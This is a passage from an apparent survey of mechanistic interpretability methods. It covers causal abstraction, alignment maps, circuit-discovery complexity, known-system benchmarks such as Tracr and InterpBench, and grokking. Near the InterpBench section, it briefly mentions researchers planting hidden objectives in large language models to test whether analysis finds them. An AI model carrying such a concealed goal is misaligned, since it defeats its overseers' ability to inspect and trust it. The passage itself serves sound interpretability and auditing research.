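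*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for this kind of ambiguity in 2025. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, and listed every candidate explanation. Neither starting with a circuit nor starting with an algorithm led to a single answer. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

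The criteria themselves allowed many explanations. Because the search was exhaustive, this result can't be due to an analyst overlooking evidence that favored one of them. But some of the explanations may describe the same thing in different words, so we can't tell from their number how much they disagree.

### When the translation does the work

The analysts of the four-unit network intervened on individual units. When a network spreads a variable across several units, as cart B does, researchers first use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to translate a layer's activity into a new set of numbers. They replace some of these numbers with those from another run, translate the result back into activity, and let the network continue. Researchers usually train the map until the replacements have the effects that the proposed algorithm predicts.

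The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated this map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can pass the test on any network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as it is for pieces of text.
- No two inputs produce exactly the same activity in any layer.
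- In every layer, there is some pattern of activity that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, although they acknowledge that the second or third can fail in some settings.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates how a false explanation can pass. Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that one of its layers stores *a* + *b* separately from *c*. Each input produces its own pattern of activity in the layer, so a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can label the pattern for (1, 2, 3) "*a* + *b* = 3, *c* = 3" and the pattern for (4, 1, 2) "*a* + *b* = 5, *c* = 2". Replacing the first label's value of *a* + *b* with the second's gives "*a* + *b* = 5, *c* = 3". The map can then turn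 this label back into any pattern of activity that makes the later layers output 8. The analyst records a success, but the map did the addition that she attributes to the network.

Proving that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. Their first network received four lists of numbers and had to answer yes if the first two matched and the last two matched, or if neither pair did. The researchers proposed that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect a layer's activity, this explanation fit the third layer much less well than the earlier ones. An analyst might have taken this as evidence of where the network stores the comparisons. With more powerful non-linear maps, however, the explanation fit every layer almost perfectly. These maps reached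 over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

Another proposed algorithm, which copies the first list and computes the answer directly from the copy, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it. So in practice, analysts can't yet match every algorithm to every network.

The researchers also tested language models from Pythia, a family with public training data and checkpoints. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Of the models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But non-linear maps achieved a perfect score on models of every size when the weights were random. A random model has no mechanism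 for completing such sentences, so the score can only reflect what the map has learned.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for.

### Which restriction, and why

Limiting the maps to linear ones makes the test somewhat informative. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, a linear map's score rose with the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. The model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. The most complicated non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first, so its score didn't show whether the model could do the task.

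It is harder to explain why the maps should be linear. One argument is that each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activity it receives, so it can directly read information that the network stores linearly. It is less plausible that the next layer uses a variable if an analyst needs an extra eight-layer network to extract it. Linear maps also have much less room for a lookup table. A rotation of 16 units has only 120 adjustable numbers, however many inputs the analyst tests, and it can't treat each input as a special case.

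These are good reasons to try linear maps first, but they don't show that networks store everything linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them to favour linear representations but that they can't justify this intuition formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so even these maps may learn part of the task.

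Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a complicated probe can memorise the answers instead of revealing what the network represents. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or preferring probes with short descriptions. They never agreed on a rule, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

Their own experiments suggest two checks. One is to test a map on inputs unlike those used to train it. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new, which suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names. The other is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If the score is just as high, the score on the trained network is not evidence about what training produced.

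These checks can expose an explanation that depends on an overly powerful map, but they don't guarantee a single explanation. The two analysts of the "exclusive or" network used no map and tested every possible input, and both their circuits passed.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

In a larger network, an analyst can't list every circuit, but she can run the search several times and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. It should then predict the target word.

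The rule is the same for every word, but language models copy rare words less reliably than common ones. They may therefore use a different mechanism for rare words. To test this, the researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appeared in the training data, and added a control group that mixed the bands in natural proportions. For each model, they searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across all the models.

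Their search program, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's components. It tests each one by replacing the activity it carries with activity from a corrupted input, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount, the program removes the connection. In the largest model, a typical circuit kept about 2.6% of roughly 80,600 connections.

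The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rarer words were systematically larger. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the circuits did, they found no reliable evidence that the models had specialised mechanisms for rare and common words, though the diagrams alone might have suggested this. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit generally helped with words from the other bands too. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Interchange interventions also showed that activity from one band could substitute for activity from another.

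Even repeated searches within the same band produced different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, a program that removes them one at a time keeps only some, and a small difference in the examples can change which ones. The same thing happened in the "exclusive or" network, where the order of removal decided which pair of units was left. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the extra connections to spandrels, the term Saphra used for side effects of training, but here the side effect comes from the analyst's search rather than the network's development.

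Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists if the tests couldn't have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, ignore the prompt and answer from memory. They confirmed in six models that the rules depended on different groups of components, and the same tests then correctly showed different mechanisms. They also repeated the main parts of the study on a subject-verb agreement task and got similar results.

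The phrase "one mechanism" in the paper's title is still slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The test of whether circuits transfer between bands could miss accuracy advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also didn't check whether the same component uses different features for rare and common words. The 99% is a share of the circuits' performance, not the whole model's. In the models with more than 160 million weights, the circuits recovered between 79% and 99% of the model's accuracy.

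A flaw in a common way of testing circuits may matter more for other studies. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from any component in it, even if the search removed most of those connections. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points. It also hid differences between circuits, because the extra connections could make up for whatever each circuit lacked. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing circuits with only the connections that the search kept, and running the search several times to see which connections appear in most of the results.

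### Several true descriptions

One reply to the whole worry about identifiability is that several descriptions of one network can be true together, and the Pythia results support it. A road map and a railway map of the same country can look very different and both be right. If 75 circuit diagrams are partial maps of the same mechanism, an analyst doesn't have to choose one as the true diagram.

The "exclusive or" network shows when this reply works. In the circuit that contains only *u*₁ and *u*₂, one analyst might say that *u*₁ counts the inputs that are on, and that the network answers yes if this count is more than twice *u*₂. Another might say that *u*₁ indicates whether at least one input is on. Both descriptions correctly predict the result of every swap between runs. The second differs only in ignoring whether the count is 1 or 2.

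The two descriptions disagree only if someone forces the unit to a value that no input produces. If *u*₁ is 3 and *u*₂ is 1, the total is 1 and the circuit answers yes. The counting description predicts this, while the other predicts that the circuit answers no. Either description works for understanding the circuit's normal behavior, but the counting description is better for predicting the effects of damage or tampering.

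The two original analysts disagree in a different way. Each is right that their own pair of units is enough to do the task, but would be wrong to say that the whole network uses only that pair, because both pairs are working at once. One more intervention shows this. We turn on *A* but not *B* and give *u*₃ the value it has when both inputs are off. According to the second analyst's algorithm, the answer should change to no, but *u*₁ keeps it at yes.

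An engineer who mistakes a sufficient circuit for the only one may fail to remove a behaviour. If the engineer trusted the first analyst and switched off *u*₁ and *u*₂, the network would still answer every question correctly. Large language models also have backups of this kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite studies in which other attention heads contributed more after researchers removed important ones.

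So the reply works for descriptions that predict the same result for every intervention of interest, and for claims about sufficiency, which don't compete with one another. It doesn't help with explanations that predict different results for the same intervention, since at most one of them can be right. The analyst then needs to find such an intervention and try it. For the small network, a complete account would describe both pairs of units and how their contributions combine. An analyst could find it by testing more combinations, but this soon becomes impractical because there are so many.

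### How hard the search can be

The largest Pythia model's 80,581 connections have about 10²⁴²⁵⁷ possible subsets, so nobody could try them all, but a clever method might not need to. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) investigated whether any generally efficient method could find the smallest sufficient circuit, which is the smallest group of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the others are absent. They considered one version in which the outputs must match on a single input, and another in which they must match on every possible input.

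They proved that both versions are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For example, a method whose steps double with each extra neuron would need about 10³⁰ steps for a network of 100 neurons.

Their proof turns a well-known hard problem into a question about circuits. Given a record of who knows whom in a group of people, the problem is to decide whether there are *k* people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to construct a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. It has a sufficient circuit of

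*k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2

neurons exactly when such a group exists. Four mutual acquaintances, for example, correspond to a circuit of 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast way to find the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also be a fast way to find these groups.

Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under the same kind of conjecture, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Efficient methods also can't guarantee a circuit whose size is within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest.

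They studied many more of the questions analysts ask in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). These include which neurons belong to every minimal sufficient circuit, which ones destroy a behaviour when removed, and which ones change the network's output when an analyst replaces their activity. Many of these questions are also intractable, and keeping the network shallow doesn't generally make them easier.

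Some less ambitious queries are tractable. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, but may also contain neurons it doesn't need. Suppose an analyst removes the neurons of a 1,000-neuron network in a fixed order. The whole network works and, for most behaviours, an empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron turns a working circuit into a broken one. She can find such a point in about ten tests by testing the halfway point, keeping the half of the list in which the change must occur, and repeating. But a different order may lead her to a different circuit, so this search doesn't remove the ambiguity.

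These theorems cover all possible multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network that also forms part of a transformer. That includes networks deliberately built to encode a hard puzzle about acquaintances. Gradient descent may rarely produce such networks. Engineers regularly solve large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, because the cases they meet in practice have structure that makes them easier to solve. If trained networks also have such structure, finding their circuits could be much easier than the theorems suggest.

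Nobody has shown that they do. Adolfi and colleagues say they focus on the worst case because researchers know little about which assumptions would be safe. They also think the inconsistent and unfaithful circuits found in experiments suggest that the real problem is at least as hard. They may be right, but poor search programs or loose tests, like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues criticise, could also produce such circuits.

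The theorems weaken the argument that networks are easy to study because researchers can measure and change everything in them. Adolfi and colleagues assume this complete access, and the search is still intractable in general. They conclude that efficient methods will need restricted architectures or more knowledge of the problem's structure.

Analysts can also do useful work without finding the smallest circuit, since a somewhat larger one may be good enough to predict what a model will do. Finding the smallest would not guarantee a unique explanation either. The "exclusive or" network, for example, has two smallest sufficient circuits, each with two units.

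### Whether knowledge of training would help

Knowledge of training is one possible source of the additional structure that Adolfi and colleagues want. If someone could show that a training recipe reliably produces networks whose circuits are easy to separate, analysts might be able to search those networks efficiently.

This would make the search easier, but it would not add anything to what the final weights determine. In an earlier example, a conservation law showed that a light-seeking cart with tiny starting weights could not end up with the wiring of cart B. That helps someone who hasn't seen the cart's wiring, but an analyst who has the weights already knows the wiring. Learning that training could not have produced some other set of weights doesn't help her choose between two explanations of the weights she has.

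Suppose checkpoints of the "exclusive or" network showed that *u*₁ and *u*₂ developed first and that *u*₃ and *u*₄ appeared much later. This would help explain why the network has two ways of doing the same task. It might also have led an analyst who had found only one pair to look for the other. But either pair would still be sufficient for the task now, and calling the older pair the real mechanism would confuse how the network developed with how it currently works.

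Training history is more useful when an analyst has two explanations that disagree about interventions she hasn't tried. Suppose she thinks at first that they are equally likely, then sees something in the checkpoints that is four times as probable if the first explanation is true as if the second is. She should now give the first a probability of 80%. This is valuable if the decisive experiment is expensive or she doesn't know what it is. If she can run it, the result will settle the question whatever the checkpoints suggested.

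Checkpoints can also show that a test is too easy. The non-linear maps, for example, scored almost perfectly at checkpoints from before the model could do the task. But an analyst would find the same problem by trying the map on any network with random weights, which doesn't require the history of a particular run.

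## How analysis performs on systems whose workings are known

When several explanations can pass the same tests, analysts need to know how often a method finds the right one. They can't learn this from an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows the right explanation for it. They need to test the method on a system that somebody designed, analysing it as if they knew nothing about it and then comparing their explanation with the design.

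Lindsay warns that when investigators already know how a system works, they may credit a method with a discovery that their own knowledge led them to. She also worries that tidy test cases will favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. She would rather test methods on trained networks whose algorithms are still unknown. A method would pass if it led to a hypothesis that further experiments confirmed, and the most impressive result would be a mechanism nobody had thought of.

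Her proposal avoids the problem of prior knowledge but brings back the problem of identifiability, since further experiments can confirm more than one explanation. Tests on known systems are still useful because they can expose a wrong explanation that has passed every experiment the analyst thought of. Letting a program do the whole analysis, or hiding the answer from the investigator, reduces the risk that the investigator will steer the method towards that answer.

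### A robot steered by living neurons

An early test of this kind used a working version of one of Braitenberg's vehicles. *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (Marom, Meir and colleagues, 2009) describes a Lego vehicle with two ultrasonic "eyes" and a dish of cultured cortical neurons for a brain. Every five seconds, the apparatus converted the eyes' readings into electrical stimulation of the dish, using a different site for each eye. A computer program then steered the vehicle based on the neurons' response.

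The program monitored only eight neurons. Marom (2022) explains in *Biological Implementation of a Braitenberg Vehicle* that all eight respond equally to both eyes, but the order in which they first fire depends on which eye the signal came from. The program compared each new order with a stored order for each eye, using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. No learning took place, and the robot avoided the obstacles throughout a 25-minute run.

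Marom and colleagues then imagined a neurophysiologist with a different theory, that the network represents the two sides by how many spikes it fires from moment to moment, regardless of which neurons fire them. They recorded about 60 neurons, counted all their spikes in 5-millisecond bins over a tenth of a second, and trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings. The classifier correctly identified the eye in about 90% of the remaining recordings. The neurophysiologist would conclude that the total firing rate is the neural code. This would be wrong, because the program that steered the robot never used the total.

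The classifier correctly found that the spike counts contain information about which eye saw the obstacle. This is presumably because stimulating a different site sets off a different pattern of activity, which changes both the order and the counts. But decoding information from a system doesn't show that the system uses it. A probe on a language model can mislead for the same reason.

An intervention would have exposed the mistake. Suppose the neurophysiologist swaps the labels on the eight neurons before their signals reach the program, so that a left-eye order looks like a right-eye order. Every spike still happens at the same moment, so the counts stay the same. The rate theory therefore predicts that the robot will steer as before, but the robot would turn the wrong way.

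One of the paper's reviewers, Ehud Ahissar, made this point more generally. He compared the two codes to Newton's and Einstein's theories, which agree in ordinary conditions, and suggested that a suitable experiment could rule out the less universal one. Marom and colleagues replied that this might work for their robot, because it has a single design principle that could outperform the alternatives, if only narrowly. A living brain may not have such a principle, because evolution doesn't design anything. Different models might therefore perform best under different extreme conditions, and no experiment would show that one of them is the true one.

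Ahissar's side of the exchange seems stronger for neural networks. A network may well lack a design principle, but an analyst can find out whether the total activity of a layer affects the network's output by changing that activity. The reply does apply to networks that have several mechanisms for one task, like the "exclusive or" network with its two pairs of units.

Marom and colleagues are also right to doubt that many physiologists would look for an alternative to a theory that already predicts 80 to 90% of the results. Their neurophysiologist had practically unlimited access to the system, yet the wrong theory still seemed good enough to accept.

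### Treating a microprocessor as a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed how badly the usual methods of neuroscience can do on a machine that engineers understand completely. The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and (in a nearly identical version) an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon of several chips, worked out how the processor's 3,510 main transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

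Engineering students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts the instruction needs. It might then add the numbers in two small stores called registers, before fetching the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this description. The "behaviours" they studied were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

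In their best-known experiment, they damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the stated total.) No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to call some of the 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program might use.

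Suppose we remove a typewriter's keys one at a time and check which of three short poems we can still type. If only one poem contains the letter "x", then only that poem needs the "x" key. This is a correct causal finding, but it would be a mistake to call "x" the key for that poem, because any other poem with an "x" in it would need the key too. Jonas and Kording note that their lesion results are similarly unlikely to carry over to other games.

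Their other analyses also produced results that resembled findings about brains without explaining the chip.

| Analysis | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as those that store a state | The chip has one physical type, used in different arrangements |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong "tuning" to brightness in a few transistors | The tuned transistors shown have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
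| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | No influence of the accumulator, a store for results, on the registers in *Pitfall* | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

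Some of these findings are true. For example, the method that missed the accumulator's influence correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator. But someone who didn't already know how the system works couldn't tell the true findings from the false ones.

### What the chip's critics wanted instead

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues agree that the methods failed but blame the lack of any question about behaviour. They point out that the data covered ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. They think that even a complete record of a real game would not have helped, because the investigators had no hypothesis about which of countless patterns mattered. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with the game, studying how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does. She would then ask how the chip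 meets those requirements.

This advice is good for understanding *Donkey Kong* but may be less useful for understanding the chip, because most of what is distinctive about the game comes from the program in the cartridge. A different program on the same processor produces a different game, but the processor still fetches and decodes instructions in the same way. An investigator who analysed only the games could learn that something has to add up the score, and might then look for an adder, but little in the games would suggest that the machine reads its instructions from memory.

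*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what, and that more data would not have made up for that. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them, and they expect that the right structure would be reasonably easy to test once guessed. They also think the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, so that each experiment involved only one computation.

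Others would start with the smallest parts. According to NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an investigator who could set the voltages on a single transistor would soon learn how it works. She could then study a few transistors together to recognise logic gates, move on to small circuits such as adders, and eventually describe the whole chip. That could work for a processor, where engineers have built large parts out of small ones with clean boundaries. NeuWrite West concedes that nobody knows whether brains have such a structure. It is also unknown whether trained networks do.

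None of the methods Jonas and Kording tried resembles an interchange intervention. Suppose an analyst suspects that a group of wires carries the first of two numbers the chip is about to add. To test this with an interchange intervention, she finds a moment when the chip adds 2 and 3, replaces the activity on those wires with their activity from a moment when the first number was 6, and checks whether the result is 9. This tests a claim about what the wires represent, whereas a lesion shows only that something breaks. The microprocessor study is therefore strong evidence against expecting standard analyses of wiring and activity to produce an explanation by themselves, but it is only weak evidence about how well analysis works once someone has an explanation to test.

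A processor is also an unusual substitute for a neural network. Lindsay prefers to test methods on artificial networks because their units, like neurons, add up weighted signals from many others. A method that depends on this property could fail on a processor and still work on a network. To find out whether it does, researchers need neural networks whose mechanisms they already know, and there are now two ways to make them.

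### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces a transformer without training. A programmer writes an algorithm, and the compiler translates it into the transformer's weights.

The programmer uses a small language called RASP, whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position in a text separately, as a block of neurons does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does. For example, a program might compute the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", it first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to and including each position, which gives 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

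Tracr first builds a graph of these operations and lists every value that each variable could take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made block of neurons or attention head, and arranges these in layers so that each result is available before a later step uses it. No two variables share channels in the residual stream, the network's running memory. The compiled network for counting "x" has 14 channels, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. It also has a layer at each end that does nothing, because a transformer alternates between layers of attention and layers of neurons.

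Lindner and colleagues also compiled longer programs, including one that sorts numbers. For each number, the program counts how many of the others are smaller and moves the number to the position given by that count. An analyst who studies the resulting network can check her explanation against the program line by line.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are exactly zero, and no two features share a channel, although features in trained networks often seem to. Lindner and colleagues say only that gradient descent could in principle learn such weights. To make the networks more realistic, they trained an extra set of weights to compress the channels into a smaller space while preserving the computation. The compression dropped features the computation didn't need and made the less important ones overlap, as earlier work on small trained networks had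 led them to expect. But it left the underlying structure unchanged, including the parts that do nothing.

This tidiness could mislead anyone who uses compiled networks to compare methods, because a search program that ignored zeros would look excellent on them but might be useless on other networks.

### Planting a circuit by training

InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, is an attempt to get known circuits into networks that look more natural. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, took 85 circuits from compiled programs, plus a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. They assigned each component of a circuit to a place in a new transformer and trained the transformer to use it there. The quantity they minimised has three parts:

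loss = behaviour + matching + *c* × strictness.

The behaviour term rewards correct answers. For the matching term, the researchers carry out the same interchange intervention on the known circuit and on the transformer, and penalise any difference in the results. For the strictness term, they take components of the transformer that have no assigned role, replace their activity with activity from another input, and penalise the network if its answer is no longer correct. They set *c* between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

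Gupta and colleagues added the strictness term to an earlier method. Without it, networks gave the right answers and passed every swap on the assigned components, but other components still affected the output. An analyst who correctly identified one of those components would have been marked wrong under the answer key. With the term, the researchers trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed every swap of both kinds on held-out inputs.

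They then tested five programs that search for circuits. The score is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen connection from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two of the programs performed about equally well:

- ACDC, the program that Bayat Makou and colleagues used on the Pythia models.
- Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients calculated at several points between two inputs.

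Subnetwork probing, a program that learns which components it can switch off, did worse than ACDC. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork-probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier researchers had compared the two programs mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, and had found no clear difference. Plain edge attribution patching, which doesn't average its gradients, performed poorly. The ranking varied by network, and on one of them ACDC did worse than every program except plain edge attribution patching.

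These scores measure only whether a program finds the right connections, and it can find every connection without indicating what the circuit computes. The language-model agents that Khan and colleagues tested also had to explain the computation, and even the best did only moderately well at describing individual components.

However, methods that estimate importance from gradients did best at finding circuits in a more recent benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), along with methods that learn which connections to keep. *MIB* compares methods mostly on ordinary language models, where the complete answer is unknown, so it scores a circuit largely by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. The benchmark also tests how well methods locate a particular variable. The best approach for this task learned which directions in the activity to swap, using examples of the effects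 that swaps should have. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons on this task.

### How far to trust the answer key

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis because a method that can't find the circuit in these simple networks won't give faithful results in leading language models. That claim may be too strong. The planted networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every swap, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. If so, those methods failed because of how the circuit was planted, and they might do better on an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues also left out sparse autoencoders, because networks this small have too few features to test them fairly.

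The planted circuits are not entirely certain either. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their activity, some components outside the intended circuit affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may be slightly wrong, or that setting activity to zero may be an unreliable test. The strictness term would allow this result either way, because it stops the unassigned components from passing on information about the input but not from contributing a constant amount that the rest of the network relies on, like the old unit that always adds 5 in Saphra's problem of entangled parts. The "known" circuit is therefore the right answer for one kind of intervention, on inputs like those used in training.

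Gupta and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that planted networks resemble ordinarily trained ones more closely than compiled networks do. In the weights they show for one task, the planted network's spread looks much more like an ordinarily trained transformer's than the compiled network's does. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network for 11 tasks and measured accuracy after removing whatever it rejected. As they made ACDC stricter or more lenient, the planted networks' accuracy tracked the ordinary networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

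This makes the planted networks better test cases than compiled ones, but it doesn't show that they work like ordinary networks. A transformer that learns to count "x" by itself may use a different algorithm, and may spread it over many components. In InterpBench, each step has its own component because the researchers put it there, so an analyst doesn't have to work out how to divide the network into parts.

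Planting also removes the ambiguity that makes real networks hard to interpret. Suppose researchers had trained the "exclusive or" network in this way, with *u*₁ and *u*₂ as the intended circuit. When both inputs are off, all four units are at 0 and the network correctly answers no. If the researchers then replace the activity of *u*₃ with 1, its value when only *A* is on, the total becomes 1 and the network answers yes, so the strictness term penalises it. Training would push *u*₃ and *u*₄ to stop responding to the inputs, leaving one circuit for the task instead of two. A search program that always finds the planted circuit in InterpBench has therefore not been tested on a network with two circuits for the same task.

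This evidence is also limited because the networks are small and each performs one simple task. Researchers have planted hidden objectives in much larger language models, but those tests can only check whether an analysis finds the planted goal, not whether it finds the circuit behind it.

### Rebuilding a curve detector

An analyst can also check an explanation by using it to build a replacement part. Jonas and Kording mention this as one standard of understanding, saying that an investigator understands a brain region if she can describe it accurately enough for a fully synthetic component to replace it.

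The best example in neural networks is *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues. They studied InceptionV1, a network that Google trained to classify photographs. Some of its units detect curved edges, and each responds most strongly to curves that face a particular way. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network builds these detectors over several layers. Early units respond to short edges at particular angles, and later ones combine these into lines and rough curves. A curve detector receives positive weights from units whose angles follow its curve and negative weights from units whose angles cut across it.

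The researchers then used the same rules to set the weights of a new network by hand, without any training. The new detectors responded to curves in much the same way as the originals.

Here the researchers test their analysis by building what it describes. Setting the weights by hand requires more understanding than training a network, because there is no gradient descent to fill in what the explanation omits. For this small part of a network, they have met Lillicrap and Kording's standard of writing a working system directly.

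Curve detection is a very small part of InceptionV1, though, and an unusually favourable one. Curves follow simple geometry, and Lillicrap and Kording expected compact models to succeed where the relevant part of the world is simple. Nobody has written a cat detector in the same way. A successful copy also proves only that the rules are enough to produce the behaviour. Cart A would pass as a copy of cart B if we looked only at how it drove. We have reason to think InceptionV1 follows these particular rules because the researchers found them in its weights.

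### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network is another kind of known system. Its weights are random, so it contains no learned mechanism to find and can serve as a control. Saliency maps and the non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues both failed this control, because they gave much the same results with random weights as with trained ones.

Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find features in another network's activity, can also give similar results for random and trained networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on the activity of both kinds of transformer. A language model then automatically wrote a description of each feature, and a test scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings, features from random transformers scored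 about as well as those from trained ones.

A random transformer still receives real text, and it turns different words into different patterns of activity. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active whenever the word "London" appears, and a language model can describe it correctly, but what it describes was already in the text. Features from trained networks may still be meaningful, but a high average score on this test can't show that they reflect something the network learned. Analysts would learn more by looking for abstract features that a random network lacks, or by intervening on a feature to see whether the trained network uses it.

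Méloux, whose team had listed every explanation that fits certain small networks, later co-wrote *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a well-known experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparent activity in parts of the salmon's brain. Such an analysis tests thousands of small regions of the brain separately, and with enough tests some will come out positive by chance. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 100,000 tests will produce about 100 false alarms.

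Interpretability researchers also search through very many units, features and circuits. Méloux and colleagues list methods of almost every kind, including some that rely on interventions, that have produced plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

A random network is only one such alternative, and often an easy one to beat. Comparing his theory with one would not have shown the neurophysiologist who studied Marom's robot his mistake, because the spike counts did carry information about which eye had seen the obstacle. He would have had to compare his theory with one based on the order of the spikes.

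## Modular addition explained from its weights and from its training

Researchers have reverse-engineered networks that learned modular addition through ordinary training, and have separately tried to derive from the training recipe what such networks should contain. Nobody designed or planted the mechanism in these networks, but the task is small enough that researchers can check an explanation on every possible input.

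Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, (*a* + *b*) mod *p* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. The network receives two numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, scores each of the *p* possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score.

### Grokking

Networks often memorise the training answers for this task well before they can answer new questions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training question right but still did badly on the test questions, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training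 data, its accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100%.

Researchers call this delayed move from memorising to generalising grokking. It seems to depend on how the network is trained. The networks in this study did not grok without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or a similar restraint. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the networks improved on both sets of questions together.

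### The algorithm in the finished weights

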